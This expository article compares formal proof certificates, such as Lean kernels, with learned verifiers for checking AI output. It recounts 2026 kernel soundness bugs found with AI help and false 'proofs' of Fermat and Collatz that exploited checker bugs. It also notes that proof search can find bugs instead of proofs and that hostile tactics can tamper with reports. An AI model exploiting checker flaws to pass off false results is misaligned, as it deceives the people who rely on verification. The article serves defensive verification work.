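# Formal proof certificates and learned verifiers as ways to check AI outputs

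## Proof certificates and learned verifiers as two ways to check AI output

A proof certificate is an object that comes with an answer and lets a simple fixed procedure confirm that the answer is right. Whoever produced the answer also does the hard part of justifying it, so only routine checking remains. A learned verifier is a second model trained to judge whether an answer is right, work that a human expert might otherwise do. Both are meant for people who rely on an AI system's output and cannot check it unaided.

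One reason people cannot check AI output is its volume. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, reports a colleague's complaint that models generate text faster than anyone can read it, so readers skim, trust and move on. Other outputs are too hard for most people to check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had stood for roughly 90 years. Hardly anyone who read the news could have judged the argument. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes both a written proof and a version in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The supplier of an answer may also have its own interests. Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand (2026), in *Verification in ML*, describe a client who gives data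 to a company, gets a trained model back, and has to trust the company completely even though it might be acting against the client.

Checking AI output in these ways is practical only because checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it, as a factoring problem from 1903 shows.

### Factoring 2^67 − 1

In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime. He was wrong, and Édouard Lucas demonstrated as much in 1876, though according to PrimePages' *193707721* he did so without finding any factors. The factors came from the American mathematician Frank Cole. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes sifting the first sixteen million whole numbers for a factor, with no luck, and then looking for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares. He arrived at

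2^67 − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783²

and since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), this gives

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

He presented the result to the American Mathematical Society that October. According to ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016), he silently worked out 2^67 − 1 on one side of the blackboard, getting 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, then multiplied the two factors on the other side and got the same number. He sat down to a standing ovation. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) adds that when E. T. Bell asked him in 1911 how long the factoring had taken, he answered "Three years of Sundays." Some of this may be embellished, and a draft history by shreevatsa, *How Cole factored 2^67*, questions both the Sundays and the applause. Either way, anyone can repeat the multiplication by hand in an hour.

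Cole is the *prover*, the person or model that produces an answer with a proof or argument for it. The two factors are the *certificate*. The checking procedure takes a number N and a pair (a, b), and accepts if a and b are both greater than 1 and a × b = N.

This procedure has *soundness*, meaning it never accepts a false claim. If N is prime, no pair passes, regardless of who supplies it or how they found it. The procedure also has *completeness*, meaning that for every composite N, some pair passes. Completeness means only that the pair exists, and Cole still needed the Sundays to find his.

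Complexity theorists state the same two conditions for claims of any kind. Let V be a fast checker that takes a claim x and a certificate w. Completeness requires that for every true x there is some short w with V(x, w) = 1. Soundness requires that for every false x, V(x, w) = 0 for all w. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the conditions in terms of provers. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can trick it into accepting a false one.

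Accepting an answer establishes only what the checking procedure tests. Multiplying Cole's two factors does not show that they are prime (they are, but 2^67 − 1 would be composite either way). It also does not show that the 21-digit number on the board equals 2^67 − 1, so Cole had to calculate that separately. The formal statement of what an answer must satisfy is its *specification*, which in this case fits on one line.

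The procedure also works only for composite numbers. A prime has no factors to exhibit, so a claim of primality needs other evidence, which for 2^61 − 1 was a long calculation. Paul Seelhoff published a proof in 1886 that this number is prime, but Cole thought it "hardly satisfactory". According to a history that shreevatsa quotes, a man named Hudelot spent 54 hours confirming the result the next year. Lucas's verdict on 2^67 − 1 was correct, but anyone who doubted it also had to redo the work.

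Now suppose that engineers train a model to label large numbers "prime" or "composite", and it correctly labels 2^67 − 1 "composite". The model gives no factors to multiply, so the only reason to believe the label is the model's record on other numbers. A good record can be misleading. Roughly one number in 46 of this size is prime, so a model that output "composite" for every input would be right about 98 percent of the time. It would also accept every false claim that a number is composite, so its *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, would be 100 percent. Someone who relies on the trained model needs to know this rate.

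### Proof assistants, kernels and learned verifiers

Few claims can be checked with one multiplication, as Cole's could. For the rest, the closest equivalent is a *proof assistant*, software that mechanically checks proofs that people or models write in a formal language. Lean and Rocq (long known as Coq) are two examples. Leonardo de Moura began writing Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that computer code is correct, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). *Lean*, a set of lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The proof that 3 is odd then consists of the value k = 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Cole's factors could play the same part in a Lean proof that 2^67 − 1 is composite. Serious proofs are much longer and draw on a shared library, Mathlib, which held 266,437 theorems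 in March 2026. AI systems can now generate the formal text, so people need not write it themselves.

A proof assistant is a large program, and most of it exists to help find proofs. The *kernel* is the small part that determines whether a proof is valid. In Lean, a proof search ends in a complete formal object, the proof term, which the kernel checks regardless of how it was found. As Freer and Subramanian point out, the searcher, whether a person, an automatic procedure or a language model, can therefore be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. The user must still trust the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to be believable: the logic, the axioms, the kernel's code, the compiler, the hardware and the definitions.

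A person still has to check the definitions. Miranda gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel can check the proof, which runs to hundreds of pages, so a person only has to confirm that the short Lean statement means the same as the ordinary one. The person can make a mistake here, and the kernel can't catch it because it has no access to what the author meant.

A *learned verifier* is a model trained to judge whether an answer or argument is correct. Its output may be a score, a label or a written critique. It doesn't require input in a formal language, so it can check a proof in English, a legal memorandum or a summary of a patient's notes. However, it is not sound, meaning that no theorem guarantees that what it approves is correct. Users instead measure its error rate on answers already known to be right or wrong, and hope that new answers are similar. This similarity is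 least certain when the system that produced the answers was trained to get the same verifier's approval.

A proof kernel's acceptance applies only to what someone has stated formally, while a learned verifier returns a score for any input. What does acceptance by each check entitle a user to believe, and about which outputs?

### From Automath to proof-carrying code

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made an early case for machine-checked proof. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* quotes him as expecting computers to check new theorems and proofs that engineering systems and programs meet their specifications. He thought such proofs might be shorter than those mathematicians accept, because a machine can do more work at each step than a human reader is willing to do.

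The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began developing a working system, Automath, at Eindhoven in 1967. His paper *The design of Automath* gives the goal as a framework for writing down mathematical theories so that a computer can verify them, on the principle that "whatever is said correctly, is correct". A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after him, if it stores each proof in full, at the lowest logical level, so that a small independent program can check it afterwards. The checker can be small even if the proof takes up several megabytes. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) sees the prime attraction as the fact that somebody who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof can write the checker.

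Robin Milner stopped storing proofs because they took up too much memory. His Stanford LCF of 1972 ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs filled it up. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each step of a proof and then discarded it, keeping only the theorem. To stop anyone from producing a "theorem" without a proof, Milner made theorems a protected data type. Only the axioms and the rules of inference could create values of that type, and the type checker of the programming language ML enforced this. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, treats that protected kernel as the defining feature of the systems that followed. Paulson also acknowledges a drawback, which is that no certificate ever leaves the system, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel itself. A system can therefore have a small checker without producing portable certificates.

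Programmers outside logic came to certificates because they needed to detect bugs. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan summed up the idea in the title of their 1989 paper, *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, an easily checked proof that no bug has compromised that output.

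Kurt Mehlhorn's slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, give the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A conventional program only answers yes or no. A certifying program also returns a colouring if the answer is yes or, if the answer is no, a closed loop with an odd number of points, around which two colours cannot alternate. Both answers come with something simple to check, unlike with prime numbers and their factors. Mehlhorn traces the concept back as far as al-Khwarizmi, but claims that he and Stefan Näher were the first to build a large software library on it, LEDA, in 1995. The name "certifying algorithm" dates from 2003.

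In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee considered how an operating system can be certain that a program from an untrusted source is safe to run. A year later, Necula set out the general method in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient then works out from the program's instructions the logical statement that the proof has to establish, and runs a simple validator on the proof. Because the recipient derives that statement, the producer cannot substitute one that is easier to prove. Once the proof passes, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

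A digital signature would have been simpler, but Necula thought it weak because it shows only who made the program, and even trusted people make errors or act maliciously. He was not worried about tampering, because if someone alters the program and the proof and the validator still accepts them, the altered program is also safe.

"Safe" here means that the code meets the published policy. Necula's example is a routine in hand-optimized assembly code that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only permitted memory and return an integer. That integer need not be the correct sum, so a routine that gets the total wrong could still carry a valid proof.

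### Trained judges since 2021

Learned verifiers for mathematics have a much shorter history. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI started from a weakness of language models, which write a solution one piece at a time and have no mechanism for correcting their errors, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the solution. They collected 8,500 school-level word problems with solutions in ordinary language. One model generated a hundred candidate solutions to a problem. A second model, the verifier, took the problem and one candidate at a time and estimated the probability that the candidate was correct. The system returned the candidate with the highest score.

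Sampling many outputs and ranking them was not entirely new. Cobbe and colleagues credit a 2020 paper that used the method to improve storytelling, guided by human preferences, and a concurrent paper by Shen and colleagues that also applied it to word problems. Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to rank candidates, which is easier than deciding whether to accept one, because the best of a hundred may still be wrong. They justify the approach by arguing that verification is generally simpler than generation. The reason is clear for factoring, but the claim is still a hypothesis to test for a model that reads written solutions.

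In the same year, Anil and colleagues returned to the complexity-theory model of a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker verifier that tries to get the answer right. They used neural networks for both and trained them against each other in what they call a prover–verifier game. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The two networks therefore gain by cooperating when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier.

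One of their tasks is to tell whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a coordinate, and the verifier examines the patch of the image there. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier should reject it. Like Cole's factors, the coordinate is small, hard to find and quick to check. But here a trained network does the checking, so the protocol may fall short of mathematical soundness. The researchers still expect it to make the whole system more reliable than the verifier would be alone.

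## How a proof kernel checks a certificate, and what its bugs mean

### One theorem, from text to proof term

The proof that 3 is odd needs only the value k = 1 and a line of arithmetic, so it is short enough to follow all the way through Lean. A user might type it like this:

```
theorem three_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 3 = 2 * k + 1 := by
  refine ⟨1, ?_⟩
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and, after the colon, states that some natural number k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1. The word `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are small programs that build proofs. `refine` sets k to 1 and leaves a gap for the proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. `rfl`, short for reflexivity, fills the gap by computing both sides of the equation and getting the same number.

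Lean checks a proof by checking types. In many programming languages every expression has a type, so 1 is a number and "hello" is a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that puts one where the other belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its proofs are the terms (expressions) that have that type. A proof of the theorem is therefore a term whose type is "some k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1", and Lean checks the proof by confirming that the term has that type.

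The user's three lines are not yet such a term. A large part of Lean called the elaborator reads the text, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the user left out. Its output here, slightly abbreviated, is

```
Exists.intro 1 (Eq.refl 3)
```

The certificate is a one-line term that uses two rules. `Exists.intro` proves that something exists, given a value and a proof that the value has the required property. `Eq.refl` is the rule that everything equals itself, so `Eq.refl 3` proves 3 = 3.

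### What the kernel does with the term

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book by Chris Bailey, describes the kernel as a minimal software implementation of Lean's logic. The kernel takes the statement and the term and works out the term's type piece by piece.

1. `Exists.intro` requires a natural number, and 1 is a natural number.
2. It also requires a proof that 1 has the property "3 = 2k + 1". The kernel substitutes 1 for k, so this proof must have the type 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
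3. The proof inside the term, `Eq.refl 3`, has the type 3 = 3. The two types look different, so the kernel computes 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and treats them as the same.
4. The whole term therefore has the type "some k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1". This matches the stated theorem, and the kernel accepts.

If the prover had used 2 instead of 1, the kernel would have needed a proof of 3 = 5. `Eq.refl 3` does not prove this, so the kernel would have rejected the term. If the claim were that 4 is odd, no value of k would work.

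Long proofs repeat the same operations many more times. The kernel also has to check definitions. Mathematicians often introduce a new kind of object in Lean with an *inductive type*, a definition that lists every way of building the object. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel has to check that the definition is legitimate and then generate the matching rule for proofs by induction. This is more complicated than comparing two sums, and several of the faults people found in 2026 were in this part of the kernel.

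None of these steps depends on who or what wrote the term, or on the elaborator being right. In a 2024 discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive), Mario Carneiro, who works on checking Lean itself, explains that the elaborator has its own type checker. The elaborator is much bigger than the kernel and more likely to have bugs, but nobody has to trust it because the kernel checks its output.

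Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used this in November 2026, when he announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a question from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he released it as a Lean library of 17 million lines. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. That might worry a journal referee, but the kernel's check doesn't depend on how well the author understands the mathematics.

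The prover's honesty does matter in one respect, because a Lean file is a program as well as a term. Its tactics can do anything on the user's computer while Lean builds the file, including interfering with the software that reports the result. Anyone who checks a Lean proof from a stranger therefore has to separate the term, which like Cole's two factors does nothing by itself, from the code that produced it.

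### What acceptance guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the permitted axioms, provided that Lean's logic is consistent, the kernel and everything it runs on work correctly, and the proof uses no other axioms.

Consistency matters because a contradiction would make every proof worthless. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so an accepted proof of it would yield proofs of every theorem and its negation. A *soundness bug* is a software fault that lets such a proof pass the check even though the rules of the logic forbid it. Developers usually report these bugs as "a proof of False", whatever theorem the finder was trying to prove.

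An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a type built to ignore their differences. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one. Users can declare more axioms, including false ones, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them.

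The trusted base of a Lean proof includes the logic, axioms, kernel code, compiler, hardware and definitions, as well as the runtime (the code that manages memory while a program runs), the operating system and the library that does arithmetic on very large numbers. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) require version 6.3.0 or newer of GMP, a widely used library of this kind, because bugs in earlier versions can make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases.

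### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

*Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest author may make mistakes but wants a valid proof, whereas malicious code is designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. The guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This needn't imply intent, because a system that searches for whatever the checker accepts may find a bug instead of a proof. The user needs the same protection whether or not the exploit is intended.

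According to the guide, it is enough for everyday work to look for the blue double tick that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. A mathematician can write the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof and carry on as if the proof existed, which helps when planning a long argument. Lean withholds the tick from a theorem that uses `sorry` directly, but the tick still appears if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is `sorry`.

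The command `#print axioms` closes this gap. Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from earlier results. A finished proof should depend on at most the three standard axioms. If the list includes any others, the theorem holds only if those axioms are acceptable.

The list may include `Lean.trustCompiler`. This name indicates native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without redoing it. Native evaluation is faster, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with every library function that has a hand-optimized replacement. If the compiled code and the kernel would get different answers, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement.

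Such differences do occur. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue ticks beside a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting out part of a string, not in the kernel. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found it while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference notes, version 4.34.0 fixes a mismatch between the function's model (the definition that Lean reasons about) and its behaviour when it runs.

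The same running copy of Lean that built the file also produces the axiom list, so hostile code in the file could still interfere. The tool lean4checker reads the definitions and proofs from the compiled files on disk and replays them through the kernel. This catches theorems that someone added to Lean's records without a kernel check, as well as accidental bugs in how Lean keeps those records. It can't help if the compiled files are deliberately malformed, or if the code took over the computer during the build.

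The guide's "gold standard" is a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, called the challenge, and the prover supplies a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which should keep the code from affecting anything outside it, and exports the proof term as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays that data through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge. Comparator's configuration file, as shown on Lean's package registry, Reservoir, also lists the axioms that a solution may use.

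The recipient decides what the proof must establish, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. Jason Rute proposed a tool of this kind for Lean in May 2025 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). He wanted people to treat any failure of the tool like a kernel bug, even if the fault lay outside the kernel, so that users would be shocked and developers would fix it quickly.

Comparator's users still have to trust the logic, the kernel, the sandbox, comparator's own code and the statement in the challenge file. They can rely less on one kernel by also checking the exported proof with another. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In January 2024 he announced a version for Lean 4, the current generation of Lean, with support from the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Comparator can optionally run nanoda as well. Another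 checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean itself, and its developers also aim to prove it correct.

These checkers need testing too. In January 2026, Joachim Breitner described a project to test them, the Lean Kernel Arena (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The arena gives each checker a text file containing an exported proof, and the checker must decide whether the proof is good or bad. Breitner deliberately left out everything else that can go wrong between a Lean file and a verdict.

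### The bugs of 2026

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its entire release history. In the summer of 2026, people found several in Lean 4 within weeks, often with the help of AI models. The same year, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant.

| Fixed in release of | What failed | Finder | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
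| July 22 | Kernel: opaque definitions (issue #14484) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator not affected |
| July 28 | Kernel: nested inductive types (issue #14576) | Ramana Kumar; Kiran Gopinathan reported it | Comparator and lean4lean affected; nanoda did not have this bug |
| September 14 | Kernel: stored results of equality tests | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda caught both known exploits |
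| September 14 | Kernel: test for whether something is a proposition | Selsam, with the same models | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
| September 14 | Runtime: reference counting, which tracks memory in use | Selsam, with the same models | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime not affected |

The July 22 bug was the least serious for people who took precautions. It let hostile code make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if that code ran in the kernel's process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) points out that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps the code out of the kernel's process, so the bug didn't affect its users.

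Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lothar Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's file, produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described the response in an August 1 postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The kernel had lacked a check in its handling of nested inductive types, whose definitions use the type itself inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller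 trees. De Moura attributed the fault to the implementation, not to Lean's theory. An ordinary user could not have triggered it by accident, because the elaborator checks the same spot and catches the error. Only code that bypassed the elaborator and sent a definition directly to the kernel could reach the bug.

Unlike the previous week's bug, this one also affected comparator, because separating the proof from its code does not help if the kernel wrongly accepts the proof.

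The developers then looked for related problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve changes, including the two July fixes. It describes five as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Most of the rest are extra checks to make the kernel more robust. Two of the five soundness problems, the nested-type bug and a fault in recognizing certain types as propositions, affected comparator users who did not also run an external checker such as nanoda.

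Selsam, who works at OpenAI, reported three more problems that the September 14 release fixed. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so the Lean Language Reference says that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for a project that only processes its own code. They are therefore less of a concern for ordinary mathematics than for checking an AI system's output, since the official guide puts unreviewed AI proofs in the untrusted category.

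Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. That would explain why different people found them at about the same time, so the cluster of discoveries doesn't show that the kernel suddenly got worse. If he is right, anyone can use the same models to find the remaining bugs, whether to report them or to pass off a false proof. A long period without reports is then weaker evidence that the kernel is sound than it used to be, unless people with strong models have been looking for bugs.

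### Does a second kernel solve the problem?

In March 2026 de Moura argued that independent kernels had caught every bug. The argument is that a false proof has to pass every kernel, and programmers who work separately seldom make the same mistake in the same place. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two kernels accepts one bad proof in a thousand and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would accept about one bad proof in a million. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* similarly says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

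The Collatz file tested this within months, because it also passed a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura explains in his postmortem that two unrelated bugs were involved. nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but it failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof relied on both bugs. He believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

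The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) draws the general lesson that a single proof can exploit the official kernel's bug together with an unrelated bug in an external checker. The one-in-a-million calculation does not apply here because it assumes that bad proofs arrive at random, and this proof was not random. If a person or a model can search for an input that passes two checkers, each checker only needs to have some bug that the same input can reach.

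De Moura concluded in August that checking with an independent kernel still works, because defeating the check took two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that users need current versions of both. This is a fair reading of the Collatz case, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file even before the Lean fix.

The September bugs make the defence look weaker. One of the false proofs that exploited them passed both the official kernel and nanoda, apparently because both had the same gap in their test for propositions, so the proof did not need a second, unrelated bug. Even when two programmers work separately in different languages, they are implementing the same rules and may overlook the same case. They may also copy from each other. lean4lean had the July bug because it ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel.

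lean4lean had the official kernel's July bug, but nanoda did not. nanoda had the September proposition bug, which lean4lean is believed not to have had. Someone who ran current versions of both would probably have caught both bugs, but someone who ran only one could have missed one. De Moura's March claim therefore holds if it means that some independent kernel would have caught each bug, but not if it means that whichever second kernel a user ran would have caught it.

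Another approach is to prove the checker itself correct. According to Mint, two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is stronger than finding no bugs in tests, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. It still relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker will never accept False has to assume something beyond that logic.

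### Checking the Riemann Hypothesis proof

People had a reason to use nearly all of these tools at once on Alpöge's 17-million-line proof. It came from an AI system, nobody could read it all, and it was presented as settling one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks on the day of the announcement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, compiled without errors. The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, which rules out both a hidden `sorry` and native evaluation. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte. This comparison guards against a prover who leaves the theorem unchanged but alters a Mathlib definition it relies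 on.

Sutherland then replayed every module through Lean's kernel and ran the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, through other checkers. nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 threads (parallel streams of computation), and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. A separate mode of con-leche confirmed that the theorems proved were the ones in the challenge file. When he last updated the page that evening, the full comparator run and the official kernel's replay of the export had not finished.

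Some checkers failed to give a verdict at first. lean4lean ran out of steps on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one of the types in the proof, so they declined it, as they should have. These were failures of completeness, not soundness, so they delayed the check but gave no reason to doubt the theorem.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on his university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all four of his checks finished on November 21 with no errors, including a run of nanoda over almost 1.5 million declarations. The same day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

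Using different checkers mattered because the proof was written for Lean 4.33.1, which was already in use before the September release with its three soundness fixes. Replaying the proof through that version's kernel alone would have been weaker evidence. A false proof would also have had to get past nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, and people had searched hard for bugs in several of these programs over the summer. That is strong evidence, but not a mathematical guarantee that every checker is sound.

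De Moura describes a smaller version of the same process in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. He says that members of the Lean community ran OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed.

### Repairing a kernel

A kernel bug can be as serious as any error a learned verifier makes, and in one way it is worse, since a proof of False can be used to prove any false theorem. But once people find a kernel bug, they can trace it to a specific fault and fix it. Gopinathan could reduce the Collatz file to the faulty step, and the developers could identify the missing check and add it. In September they also made the kernel check the induction rules it generates for itself, so that a similar mistake elsewhere would be more likely to cause a rejection.

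A learned verifier has no equivalent of the missing check. Its score for an answer depends on a very large number of learned parameters, and usually nobody can identify one of them as the mistake. Its developers can train it further on the answers it got wrong, but this may also change its verdicts on answers it had judged correctly, so they have to measure its error rate again. They cannot use the new rate to identify which of its past approvals were wrong.

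Once the kernel is repaired, anyone can recheck the old proofs, because they still exist as complete terms. Proofs that relied on the bug fail, while the rest pass and no longer depend on the faulty code. Even for the Riemann Hypothesis proof, one of Sutherland's independent checkers took less than four minutes.

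## How learned verifiers are trained

To train a learned verifier, developers collect answers, label them, and adjust the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible, without writing out the rules it applies. The meaning of the verifier's approval therefore depends on where the labels came from and what the training rewarded.

### Inputs, outputs and labels

A learned verifier takes a problem and a proposed solution. Some also take a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of grading criteria). The score may be the probability that the whole solution is correct, a number for each step, or a grade such as 0, 0.5 or 1.

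Verifiers can also be trained for subjects other than mathematics. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a verifier that scores AI-written medical notes line by line. In one note, the AI system made up a treatment plan of ibuprofen, an ice pack, a heat wrap and a neck brace for a patient with neck strain, and the verifier gave that line a score of 0.0067 out of 1. *BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for biology laboratory protocols, judges every step, names the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

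Labels are the expensive part of training a learned verifier. If a problem has a known numerical answer, a program can label any number of solutions by comparing their final answers with it. Proofs and medical notes have no such number, so a person or another model has to judge the reasoning. Much of the change in verifier design since 2021 has aimed to get better labels for less money.

### Learning from final answers

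The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 to rank solutions to school word problems came out of three stages.

1. They trained a generator on the word problems for two passes through the data. With longer training, its solutions became too alike.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A program gave a solution the label y = 1 if it reached the right final answer, and y = 0 if it didn't.
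3. They trained the verifier for one pass on these solutions to predict the label.

Training reduces the squared error (v − y)², where v is the verifier's probability that a solution is correct, and y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. An output of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 if the solution is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The usual alternative is cross-entropy, which is −log v for a correct solution and −log(1 − v) for a wrong one. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but Cobbe and colleagues found that the choice made a negligible difference. With either loss, the verifier's optimal output is the share of correct solutions among those it cannot distinguish.

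The verifier made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), and was trained to match each prediction to the whole solution's label. This was harder to learn than a single judgment at the end, but it eventually worked better. The researchers guess that it pushed the model to judge the reasoning throughout and not just memorize the right number. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that gave a single answer without a verifier.

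A solution with two mistakes that cancel out is still labeled y = 1, so training rewards the verifier for approving it. In one example that Cobbe and colleagues selected, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer, which counted as an error under its training labels. They also suspected that their verifiers often relied on fairly coarse clues, because a small verifier worked well with a large generator.

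### Learning from each step

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each step of AI-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The solutions were to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and the labellers produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A verifier trained on such labels is called a process reward model.

One of the problems asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A solution might run as follows:

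1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

After each step of a solution, the verifier predicts the label a person would give it. Training maximizes the sum of the log probabilities that the verifier assigns to the actual labels. Labeling stops at the first mistake, because later steps are hard to judge and one mistake is enough to show that the solution is wrong.

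A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. If every line above gets 0.98, the solution scores 0.89. If someone forgets to double the 7 and line 5 gets 0.1, the score drops to 0.09. Multiplication also penalizes longer solutions. A solution of twenty lines at 0.98 each scores only 0.67.

Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that had the wrong final answer, because the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on a random sample.

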